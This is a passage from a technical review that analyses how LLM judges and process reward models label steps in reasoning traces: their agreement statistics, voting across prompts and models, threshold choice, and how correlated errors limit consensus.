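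averaged over the 32 solutions. Here π(*y*ⱼ) is the probability that the model gives to token *j* after the question and the earlier tokens. A positive weight *β*ⱼ(*r* − *m*) makes the token more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. The last term holds the model close to the starting model, π₀, by penalising large changes in the probability of the whole solution. Its strength, *τ*, was 0.001.

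The step labels affect a token's weight only through *β*ⱼ, which equals 0.5 for tokens in the accepted steps of a wrong solution and 1 for all other tokens. If 24 of the 32 solutions to a question are right, then *m* = 0.75 and every token of a right solution has a weight of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. In a wrong solution, a token in a rejected step has a weight of −0.75, and a token in an accepted step has half that, −0.375.

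The main experiment therefore still penalises the accepted steps, but less heavily. The team also tried other values of *β* between −1 and 1. As they lowered *β* from 1, the average AIME score first rose and then fell. Even at −0.5, where training rewards the accepted steps, the score was higher than with the full penalty.

The penalty on a wrong solution is proportional to *m*, so the labels have the most effect on questions the model usually gets right. If only 8 of the 32 solutions were right, the two weights in a wrong solution would be −0.25 and −0.125, and a wrong label would do less damage.

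*ResRL* (ICML 2026) addresses the same problem by comparing solutions with each other. It tries to separate out the content that right and wrong solutions share, so that penalizing the wrong ones does not suppress that content.

### How often the two judges agreed

Yang and colleagues report that labelling with the PRM alone accepted 38 million tokens, Claude alone accepted 65 million, and the two together accepted 26 million. Subtracting these figures gives the rest of the table, in millions of tokens.

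| | PRM accepts | PRM rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude accepts | 26 | 39 | 65 |
| Claude rejects | 12 | 41 | 53 |
| Total | 38 | 80 | 118 |

The judges gave the same label to 26 + 41 = 67 million of the 118 million tokens, or 57%. That is only slightly more than the 65 million, or 55%, on which a PRM that accepted everything would have agreed with Claude.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for agreement that arises by chance. It is

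*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own acceptance rate but labelled independently of the other. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude accepted 55.1% of the tokens and the PRM 32.2%, so

*p*ₑ = 0.551 × 0.322 + 0.449 × 0.678 = 0.482

*κ* = (0.568 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482) = 0.17

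Independent judges would have jointly accepted about 21 million tokens, against the actual 26 million.

These figures are calculated from published totals, which are rounded to the nearest million. The rounding alone could put kappa anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.20. The totals also count tokens rather than steps, so a long step weighs more than a short one, and agreement per step could be higher or lower.

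Even so, the agreement looks poor beside that in other projects. In *GRACE* (2026), where the task is to judge whether each step is faithful to a source text, a panel of LLM judges was unanimous on 79.2% of steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human annotators on 664 items from scoring rubrics and reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.76 is "substantial" agreement and 0.17 is "slight". The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

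Two accurate judges agree often because both are usually right, so low agreement is a concern even though the intersection rule gains most when judges make different mistakes. When two judges give a step opposite labels, exactly one of them is wrong. Claude and the PRM disagreed on 43% of tokens, so their error rates must add up to at least 43%, whether or not the errors are independent.

It is harder to tell how the errors divide between the judges, because Yang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Beyond the First Error*, they had people check three other LLM judges that followed nearly the same rules. A label counted as right only if the reason for it was also sound. OpenAI's o1 was right on 96.3% of steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 72.6% and GPT-4o on 66.8%. The figure for o1 may be too high, because the team had also used o1 to help label the test set.

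If Claude 3.7 Sonnet were as accurate as o1 on these solutions, the PRM would have to be wrong on at least 39% of the tokens, and intersection would mostly discard correct steps. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet were only as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the PRM could be wrong on as few as 16% of the tokens, and there would be many Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistakes for it to catch.

There is good reason to doubt the PRM on long traces. Yang and colleagues picked it because it does well on ProcessBench, and in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen's PRM still had the best overall score on that benchmark in September 2026. But ProcessBench solutions are short. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,236 long traces that people had labelled section by section. The 7B PRM found 30.3% of the wrong sections,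 and only 35.0% of the sections it flagged were wrong. The 72B version did slightly worse.

LLM judges also performed poorly. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57.2% of the wrong sections, with a precision of 37.4%. The judges' performance fell markedly once traces reached 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, whereas the PRMs' performance was lower but steady. Since the wrong solutions in BCPG-NSA average about 7,900 tokens, it is reasonable to add a PRM to an LLM judge, but these results don't show that this particular PRM adds enough.

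Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions. Claude is instructed to accept a correction after a mistake. The PRM received no such instruction, and Qwen had cut off the PRM's training solutions at the first error.

### Five answers out of 2,400

Yang and colleagues trained the model once with the full penalty on every wrong token and once with each set of labels, always with *β* = 0.5. They ran each trained model 40 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the 30 of AIME 2025. The last column gives the scores as numbers of right answers.

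| Step labels | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average | Right answers of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.50 | 52.00 | 61.25 | 1,470 |
| Claude alone | 72.17 | 53.33 | 62.75 | 1,506 |
| PRM alone | 70.58 | 55.58 | 63.08 | 1,514 |
| Both | 72.17 | 54.42 | 63.30 | 1,519 |

The team conclude that requiring both judges to agree gives the best results. They suggest that the stricter rule keeps higher-quality steps and avoids either judge's false accepts. But requiring agreement beats the PRM alone by 0.22 points, or five answers out of 2,400.

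A gap of this size is well within the noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the same model's scores on a 30-problem AIME exam, with 32 samples per problem, had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points across repeated tests. If the noise here is similar, the difference between two models' averages over two exams would have about the same standard deviation, or slightly less with 40 runs.

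The ranking of the methods also differs between the two exams. On AIME 2024, Claude's labels alone match the intersection, and the PRM's labels bring almost no improvement. On AIME 2025, the PRM's labels alone do best, scoring 55.58 against 54.42 for the intersection. Since the order changes from one year's problems to the next, sixty problems are too few to rank the methods reliably. More runs would not help, because they would only measure performance on the same sixty problems more precisely.

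Averaging over forty runs is still much better than relying on one. As *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out, solving one more problem on a 30-problem exam moves a single-run score by about three points. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) tests another offline method by training a much smaller model with five random seeds. On AIME 2024, the differences between seeds were as large as the gains from the method. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a smaller spread of 0.3 points over three training runs, so the variation from training differs a good deal between set-ups.

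The evidence that step labels help at all is stronger. All three sets of labels beat the full penalty, and the intersection beat it by 2.05 points, or 49 answers, roughly two to three times the likely noise from testing. After a second round, in which each model trained on its own solutions to 1,000 harder problems, BCPG-NSA still led, averaging 63.88 against 62.42 for the version without step labels. Results on other tests were mixed. In the first round, BCPG-NSA scored 0.58 points higher than that version on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 0.62 lower on MATH500, where both were already above 93%.

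Even the 2.05 points may not come entirely from correct labels. Halving the penalty on accepted steps also lowers the total penalty on wrong solutions. Counted by tokens, Claude's labels remove about 28% of it, the PRM's 16% and the intersection's 11%. This reduction might help regardless of which tokens receive it. One could test this by accepting a random 22% of the tokens, the same share as the intersection, and training with the same *β*. Yang and colleagues report no such control.

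The differing totals also complicate the comparison between judges. At a fixed *β*, a lenient judge changes the training more than a strict one does, so the best *β* for Claude's 65 million tokens may not be the best for the intersection's 26 million. Tuning *β* separately for each set of labels would make the comparison fairer.

The intersection still did at least as well as either judge alone while accepting the fewest tokens, so the steps on which both judges agree may well be the more valuable ones. But on these figures, a developer with only the PRM would have got nearly all of the benefit without Claude.

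### A threshold chosen to match the other judge

To turn the PRM's scores into labels, Yang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one at which the PRM's labels agreed most with Claude's. This method needs no human labels and is sensible if Claude is nearly always right, but if Claude makes many mistakes, the search favours thresholds that reproduce them.

An invented example shows the danger. Of 100 steps, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The LLM judge accepts all the correct steps and 20 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 75%. With a threshold of 0.6, the PRM accepts 55 correct steps and 18 wrong ones, and the LLM judge also accepts 15 of those 18. With a threshold of 0.8, the PRM accepts 50 correct steps and 4 wrong ones, and the LLM judge also accepts all 4 wrong ones.

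| Threshold | PRM labels that match the LLM judge's | PRM labels that are right | Precision of the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 87 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 74 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 93% |

The search would choose 0.6 because the PRM then shares more of the LLM judge's false accepts, even though 0.8 gives more accurate PRM labels and a much cleaner intersection. A second judge is useful where it does not make the same mistakes as the first, and choosing a threshold for agreement tends to remove those disagreements.

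This makes the PRM less independent of Claude, but the effect is limited because the search sets only one number and doesn't change how the PRM ranks the steps. The PRM and Claude still agree little beyond chance, with a kappa of about 0.17.

The search makes the low kappa more striking. If the team measured agreement on these same solutions, none of the other thresholds they tried would have made the two judges agree more often. Raw agreement is also a poor target when one judge accepts more than half of everything, since a threshold of zero would already have given about 55% agreement. Maximising kappa would at least have avoided rewarding the PRM for a high acceptance rate.

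A threshold that works on one set of solutions may also fail on another. On the long traces in *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues found that the same PRM accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it accepted were wrong. In BCPG-NSA, it was much stricter than the language model and accepted only a third of the tokens. The wrong solutions in BCPG-NSA came from a different model and were divided into steps differently, and either difference could shift the scores.

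He and colleagues therefore avoided borrowed thresholds and flagged a section as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. This cutoff adapts to the scores but not to the number of sections that are actually wrong. Their other test, which needs no threshold, found that the section with the 7B PRM's lowest score contained an error in 49% of traces. The PRM's ranking therefore holds some information, even where its labels are poor.

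The team could choose the threshold better with a few hundred human-labelled steps. It could pick the threshold at which steps accepted by both judges are most often correct, while still keeping enough steps. It could also use the sample to measure each judge's accuracy alone and check whether requiring both to accept a step reduced false accepts.

### Equal credit and slow labels

One of the two limitations Yang and colleagues acknowledge is that the labels are binary, so every accepted step gets the same reduction in its penalty. They suggest having the judges give continuous scores and combining these into a weight for each step. The PRM already produces such a score, but the threshold converts it to a binary label.

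A finer score would still measure correctness, and a correct step can be useless. He et al. had people judge usefulness separately and found that 27% of the reasoning in long traces was redundant. About 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work did not help it reach the right answer. In the multiples-of-7 solution, step 1 sets up the whole calculation and step 5 mostly confirms what step 4 found, but both have the same label. Reducing the penalty on every correct step may therefore protect some repetition along with the good reasoning.

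The other limitation is that labelling requires two judges for every wrong solution. Yang and colleagues propose training a dedicated model on the labels to make this faster. They describe such a model in *Beyond the First Error*, but they trained it on labels from an LLM judge alone.

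## Majority votes among prompts and among models

A vote between two judges cannot settle a disagreement about a step, and Claude and the PRM disagreed on 43% of tokens. A project can get more votes by giving the same model several prompts or adding other models. *AURORA* (2025) describes a PRM whose training labels came from one model given several prompts. For *GRACE*, three models labelled each step, and people then labelled some of the traces on which the models disagreed.

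### One model under several prompts

AURORA's judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that Zhang and colleagues used to check their Monte Carlo labels. Five models generated the solutions so that the PRM would learn from a range of styles. The judge split each solution into steps by meaning and then labelled every step, including those after the first error.

The judging prompts differ in two respects. They contain different worked examples of the task, and some tell the judge to read the question again before answering. The team's idea was that each prompt would tilt the judge towards slightly different mistakes, which would partly cancel out. (The main text mentions three prompts, but the appendix lists four.)

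The judge labels each solution several times under each prompt. Let *v*(*h*, *g*) be its label for a step on attempt *g* with prompt *h*, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. With *H* prompts and *G* attempts at each, the final label is

*r* = (1/*H*) × Σₕ mode{*v*(*h*, 1), …, *v*(*h*, *G*)}

where the mode is the most common value. Suppose there are three prompts and five attempts at each. The judge accepts a step four times under prompt A, three times under prompt B and once under prompt C. The modes are 1, 1 and 0, so the label is 2/3. It records that one prompt led the judge to reject the step, but not that the vote under prompt B was close.

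To test the judge's labels, the team compared them with human labels on UniversalBench, its own collection of solutions, which includes long traces with self-corrections. Four prompts used one at a time gave F1 scores between 75.6 and 76.9. A majority vote among the prompts scored 76.5, slightly below the two best individual prompts, while averaging scored 80.0.

The 3.5 points that averaging gains over voting probably come from a better threshold or a better way of breaking ties. F1 needs yes-or-no labels, so the team had to apply a threshold to the averages, and a threshold of one half would give the same labels as a majority vote except where the prompts split evenly. If this explanation is right, the main advantage of averaging is that a developer can decide afterwards how many prompts must accept a step, up to requiring all of them, which is the intersection rule.

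AURORA's team trained its PRM to directly predict the share of prompts under which the judge accepts a step. A correct step can score 1 on this measure however hard the rest of the problem is. Zhang and colleagues found that soft labels did much worse than hard ones, but their soft labels measured how often completions succeeded.

### What more attempts, prompts and models can correct

Repeated attempts correct only random variation. If the judge labels a step correctly 70% of the time, a majority of five independent attempts is right 84% of the time, but if it labels the step correctly 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages the scores of eight attempts instead, which estimates the judge's expected score without changing it.

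Using several prompts can also correct mistakes that depend on the wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how common these mistakes are in general judging tasks, such as rating answers and dialogue. They used Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. When they ran the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89 with almost no randomness in sampling and 0.39 at a common setting for random sampling. They then tried five prompts that people had judged equivalent, again with almost no randomness. Kappa averaged 0.40, so rewording the prompt changed the labels about as much as ordinary sampling did. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

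The judges were more consistent across prompts on questions with clearer criteria. Kappa was 0.47 for whether an answer was correct and 0.69 for whether it followed from a source text. Labelling steps is more like these tasks than like rating dialogue, which may be why AURORA's four prompts scored so similarly.

Rewording a prompt can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a judge doesn't know that a theorem requires a function to be continuous, it will probably accept a step that ignores this condition, whatever the prompt. Another model may know the condition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten models under three levels of prompt detail and found that the choice of model mattered most. In one task, the models judged whether an answer to a difficult question was right, given the true answer. They averaged 96.5% accuracy,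 but the share of their errors that were false accepts differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. More detailed prompts lowered this share by 28.9 points. Two models can therefore be equally accurate but err in opposite directions, which makes them useful to combine in a vote.

Subasic and colleagues nevertheless got better results from votes among prompts than from votes among models or a mixture of both. Their main concern was sensitivity to wording, which a vote among prompts addresses directly. The result may therefore not carry over to step labels, where a judge's main weakness is often that it misses the error.

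*CyclicJudge* (2026) makes the same distinction statistically. It divides the variation in benchmark scores into random noise and each judge's consistent tendency to score above or below the panel average. It shows that taking more samples reduces only the noise, while rotating through the judges cancels their individual tendencies. But the analysis takes the panel's average as the standard, so it doesn't count a mistake made by the whole panel as bias. Different models may well share mistakes, for instance because they learned from similar data.

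### The reference answer

AURORA's judge also receives the problem's reference answer, which needs to contain only the final result. If a solution to the multiples-of-7 problem ends with 2,093 and the reference answer is 2,107, the mismatch indicates an error, but the judge still has to find the step where it occurred. The reference helps less when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, and may even make the judge more likely to accept that step. Every prompt includes the same reference, so a wrong reference can bias every vote in the same direction.

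The trained PRM can also use a reference answer. During training, the team included the answer with probability one half so that the PRM would learn to work with and without it. The published code for the resulting model, infly's *Universal-PRM-7B*, adds either the reference or a sentence stating that there is none to the question. In the code's example, the reference is a complete worked solution rather than just a number.

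The team tested the PRM both ways:

| Benchmark | F1 without the reference answer | F1 with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| UniversalBench | 73.8 | 74.6 |

The gains for the PRM are small. The team did not report a similar test for the judge, where the reference might matter more because it affects all the training labels.

Universal-PRM-7B's headline ProcessBench score is 74.3, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's released 7B PRM. Nearly all of this lead comes from the grade-school problems, where Universal-PRM-7B scores 85.8 and Qwen's PRM 82.4. On each of the three harder parts, the difference is 0.1 points. The headline score matches the one Universal-PRM-7B gets with the reference answer, which Qwen's PRM does not use. Without the reference answer, the lead shrinks to 0.2 points. A developer choosing among solutions to new problems has no reference answer,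 so for that purpose the two models are about equally good.

The AURORA and Qwen PRMs started from the same base model, and both teams used the same 72-billion-parameter judge, but only Qwen's labels also had to pass a check by Monte Carlo estimation. The tie between the two PRMs therefore suggests that a judge's labels alone can be good enough, at least when the judge sees the reference answer and votes under several prompts. But the two projects used different problems and solutions, so this result does not replace the direct comparison missing from Qwen's larger run.

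The difference is larger on UniversalBench, where Universal-PRM-7B averaged 74.5 and Qwen's PRM averaged 65.6. Much of the gap came from long traces. UniversalBench is a less neutral test, because AURORA's team built it and split its solutions using methods similar to those used for the training data. The judge's averaged labels scored 80.0, so Universal-PRM-7B did not fully match the judge it learned from.

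### Three models and three tiers

GRACE covers questions answerable from a supplied text. Some require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others come from reasoning exams for graduate schools and the Chinese civil service. Ten models wrote about 160,000 traces containing more than 640,000 steps.

A step is *faithful* if the text states or implies every claim the step makes. A true step can still be unfaithful. In one trace, the model correctly wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but the step was unfaithful because the passages did not mention this. Each unfaithful step also gets one of eight error types, four for questions about evidence and four for questions about logic. An *overreaching claim*, for example, goes further than the text supports. One passage said that almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas, and a step claimed this of every advance.

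The judges were one of Google's Gemma 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Each received the source text, all the steps and the relevant list of error types. All three agreed on faithfulness for 79.2% of steps. When three judges split over a yes-or-no label, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between two judges was 79.2% + 20.8%/3, or about 86%.

Unanimity on the error type was lower, at 62.1%. Noticing an error is easier than classifying it, and several types overlap. For example, a step that ignores a qualification in the text could be an overreaching claim or a rule violation.

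The GRACE team used the votes to sort steps into three tiers. A *gold* step has unanimous labels for both faithfulness and error type. A *silver* step has at least two judges who agree on both. All other steps are *disputed*. These invented votes show how the rule works:

| Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching claim | Overreaching claim | Overreaching claim | Gold |
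| Faithful | Faithful | Rule violation | Silver |
| Overreaching claim | Rule violation | Faithful | Disputed |

In the last row, a majority vote would settle that the step is unfaithful, but no two judges agree on why.

A trace takes the tier of its worst step, so nine gold steps and one disputed step make a disputed trace. This is a sensible precaution if a model will learn from the whole trace, but it favours short traces. If the judges were unanimous on 79.2% of steps, and each step were independent of the others, all the faithfulness labels would be unanimous in 39% of four-step traces and 10% of ten-step traces. Errors tend to cluster, so the real decline with length is probably gentler.

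The number of judges also affects how many items look certain. A gold tier can be larger because fewer judges had a chance to disagree. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents handle risk, a panel of five judges was unanimous on 86 of 243 items. A panel of three of those judges was unanimous on 122, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower (74.7% compared with 76.5%).

The GRACE team built a training set of 6,915 traces and 29,612 steps from the traces with high agreement. Half of the traces contain an unfaithful step, and these came from the gold tier where possible and otherwise from silver. The fully faithful traces were all gold. The team reports no human check of the gold labels, but the indirect evidence for them is good. After the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was trained on this set, its F1 for finding unfaithful steps, measured against human labels, rose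 from 49.6 to 71.2.

### Sending the disputes to people

For its test set, GRACE instead used traces on which the judges disagreed most, balanced across the models that wrote them. The set has 437 traces and 2,044 steps. Four trained annotators worked in two pairs, with both members of a pair independently labelling every step of a trace, and a fifth person with research experience settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed on most steps, with a kappa of 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.75 for error type, even though the judges had disagreed on these traces.

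This puts expensive human work where the automatic labels are least certain, but it misses errors in the unanimous labels. Suppose, as an invented example, that three judges label 1,000 steps and agree unanimously on 792, of which 5%, or about 40, are wrong. On the other 208 steps, the majority label is wrong in 40% of cases, or about 83. If people review only the 208 disputed steps and make no mistakes, they remove two-thirds of the errors with about a fifth of the work. The 40 or so errors among the unanimous labels remain, and the votes can't be used to find them.

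For *AudioProcessBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had two models from different families label each step, to make shared mistakes less likely. People reviewed every trace on which the models disagreed and a random sample of 200 traces on which they agreed. In this sample, two human annotators agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions and more than 85% of error types. The researchers take this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable, but it shows only that the human annotators agreed with each other. A more useful figure would be how often the annotators overturned a label that both models had given.

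GRACE does not report how often its judges' majority matched the human labels, although the test set would allow the comparison. It does report how each model did alone:

| Model | F1 for faithfulness | F1 for error type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 75.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is hard to interpret because the model was not on the panel. Choosing traces for the panel's disagreements selects for mistakes by those three models, while Gemini's mistakes did not affect the choice. The low scores are also a poor guide to the panel's accuracy on the full 160,000 traces, because the test set leaves out most of the easy ones.

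The same experiments show how much clear instructions help a judge. Without the list of error types, Gemma's F1 for faithfulness fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and the smaller Qwen model's fell from 74.6 to 68.7. These losses are larger than the 3.1 points AURORA gained by averaging over prompts instead of using the best one. The benchmarks differ, but it seems worth improving a single prompt before using several.

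### Agreement on the wrong category

When a panel consists of two Qwen models and Gemma, a tendency the Qwen models share can decide the majority, even if it leads them to the wrong label. The GRACE team had Gemma and Qwen write free-form criticisms of the same steps, then matched each criticism to the nearest error type. On the logic questions, 25.7% of Qwen's criticisms fell under *reversed reasoning*, in which a step reverses a logical or causal relationship, compared with 13.3% of Gemma's. The models used the same categories but applied them differently.

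Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, used three judges from different model families, but much smaller ones, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges sorted each sentence of a trace into one of six types of behaviour, such as checking a result or changing strategy, and the majority decided. Cohen's kappa was 0.72, which counts as substantial agreement, but they report no comparison with human labels.

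Three small models could agree because they respond to the same surface cues. All three may label a sentence that begins with "Wait" as an expression of doubt, even when it corrects a calculation. Most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence corrected an error or changed strategy. This distinction matters for the team's findings because, in four models trained to imitate R1, changes of strategy statistically accounted for much of the link between a problem's difficulty and the path of the model's internal states, while self-corrections accounted for almost none. If the judges systematically labelled corrections as changes of strategy, part of that contrast could come from labelling errors.

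Judges that agree closely with one another can still match another standard very poorly. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), three judges were highly consistent, but their majority vote matched labels computed from a model's internal activity in only 24% of cases.

A small sample of human labels can show which categories an LLM judge can handle. For *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of reasoning that leads to biased answers, two people labelled 100 traces, and the team compared those labels with an LLM judge's in each category. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 for the clearest categories and from 0.30 to 0.46 for two vaguer ones. The team dropped two other categories because kappa stayed below 0.3.

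## How shared errors limit agreement among judges

A label that every judge gives is wrong only when they all make the same mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence the more their mistakes overlap. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured this overlap among models that solve the same problem. Each model answers once without seeing the others' work, and the panel returns the most common answer. The study measures agreement on final answers, not on steps, and no model judges a solution. The mathematics of how errors coincide still applies to step labels, because it depends only on the models' accuracy and the overlap of their errors, but the panels' accuracy does not carry over, because a problem has many possible wrong answers and a step has only one wrong label.

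### The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer

Liu describes a panel of *M* models by their average accuracy *a*, their error correlation *ρ*, and the chance *s* that an erring model gives the wrong answer that other erring models tend to give. The correlation is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same problems.

To connect the three, Liu assumes that each problem has its own difficulty, measured by the probability that a model solves it. Across problems, this probability follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of *a* and a spread that produces the correlation *ρ*. The models err independently on any one problem, but their errors overlap across problems because some problems are hard for all of them.

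The chance that all *M* models agree on one wrong answer is then

*F* = *s*ᴹ × (1 − *a*) × [(1 − *a*)*k* + 1]/(*k* + 1) × … × [(1 − *a*)*k* + *M* − 1]/(*k* + *M* − 1)

where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1. The factor 1 − *a* is the chance that the first model errs. The next factor is the chance that the second errs given that the first did, and so on up to the last model. These factors grow, because each error is further evidence that the problem is hard. If *ρ* is close to 0, *k* is very large and every factor is about 1 − *a*, as for independent models. Finally, *s*ᴹ is the chance that all *M* errors land on the same wrong answer.

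Liu calls *F* the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect these cases. On ten-option multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the formula predicted a floor of 41%, but the actual floor was 14.3%, because wrong answers were spread across several popular options rather than concentrated on one. A refined version that allows for several common wrong answers predicted 15.5%. Across seven benchmarks, it predicted the panel's accuracy to within 2.8 percentage points on average.

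### Binary labels

Step labels don't need this refinement. If two judges both mislabel a step, they must have given it the same label, so *s* is 1 and *s*ᴹ drops out.

As an illustration, take judges that each label 80% of steps correctly, and borrow the correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different families. Then *k* = 1/0.47 − 1 = 1.128, and (1 − *a*)*k* = 0.2 × 1.128 = 0.226. The chances that two and three judges are all wrong are

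two judges: 0.2 × 1.226/2.128 = 0.2 × 0.576 = 11.5%

three judges: 0.115 × 2.226/3.128 = 0.115 × 0.712 = 8.2%

Independent judges would all be wrong on 4% and 0.8% of steps. The same assumptions give the rest of this table.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 68% of steps | 83% of steps |
| Labels that are right where two agree | 94% | 86% |
| Labels that are right where three agree | 98% | 89% |
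| Labels that are right by majority of three | 90% | 82% |

When judges' errors are correlated, a majority vote among three of them gets 82% of labels right, only two percentage points more than one judge alone. A consensus filter does better, but one in seven of the labels it keeps is still wrong. Three such judges would be unanimous on 75% of steps, close to the 79.2% in GRACE, so judges can agree often and still share many mistakes.

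The two-judge figure does not depend on the Beta distribution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for two judges with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

chance that both err = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here it gives 0.04 + 0.47 × 0.16 = 11.5% again, where 0.04 is the overlap expected by chance and 0.47 × 0.16 is the extra overlap from correlation.

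The three-judge figure depends on the Beta distribution because the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often three or more all fail, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. In the illustration, all three judges could err together on anywhere from 3.0% to 11.5% of steps. The maximum is 11.5% because that is how often any two judges err together. The minimum is 3.0% because each judge errs on 20% of steps and shares 11.5% with each of the other two. Those shares add up to 23%, so they must overlap on at least 3% of steps, where all three judges err.

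Chen also found that all 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. That was about 2.5 times as many as the correlations predicted. Some of the excess probably comes from grading. In Liu's tests, a single model given twelve attempts at each problem answered all but seven of the 500 correctly at least once, so at least ten of Chen's 17 were solvable.

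First-error labels allow more possible wrong answers. A solution with 12 steps has 13 possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error", and 12 of them are wrong. Two judges that both err may therefore name different steps, in which case a consensus filter will discard the solution. But lenient judges tend to make the same mistake of reporting no error. If half of all wrong labels were "no error" and the rest never matched, *s* would be 0.5, and two judges like those above would agree on a wrong label for 0.25 × 11.5% = 2.9% of solutions.

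### Measured correlations

Liu compared three kinds of panel on five benchmarks. The average error correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different families. Using different models clearly lowered the correlation, but it is unclear whether using different families lowered it further. The mixed-family panel had a higher correlation than the Qwen panel on three of the five benchmarks. Its lower average comes mostly from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and without that exam both panels average 0.49.

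Other studies from 2026 measured models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for e-commerce data. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading the verdicts both from the models' text output and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

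| Source | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Solving problems | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen | Answering a mix of benchmark questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judging e-commerce labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | Judging pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging claims, read with probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |

None of these tasks is step labelling, where the errors of a language model and a PRM could be less correlated. Claude and Qwen's PRM, for instance, agreed little beyond chance, though that may only mean that one of them was often wrong. If the correlation were 0.26 instead of 0.47, two judges that are each 80% accurate would both be wrong on 8.2% of steps, still about twice the 4% for judges whose errors are independent.

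Kohli converts correlation into a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For *n* judges it is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of *ρ* = 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. As a panel grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*, so at this correlation even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. Changing the prompt or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. The same may happen in step labelling, where LLM judges usually reason at length.

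Some of the errors that judges shared in Kohli's study may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 votes, and the panel still beat every one of them. Kohli's panel matched its best judge on one dataset and did worse on three others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting helps least when one judge is much better than the others,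 because they can outvote it. But a project needs some human labels to find out which judge is best.

### Accuracy matters more than family

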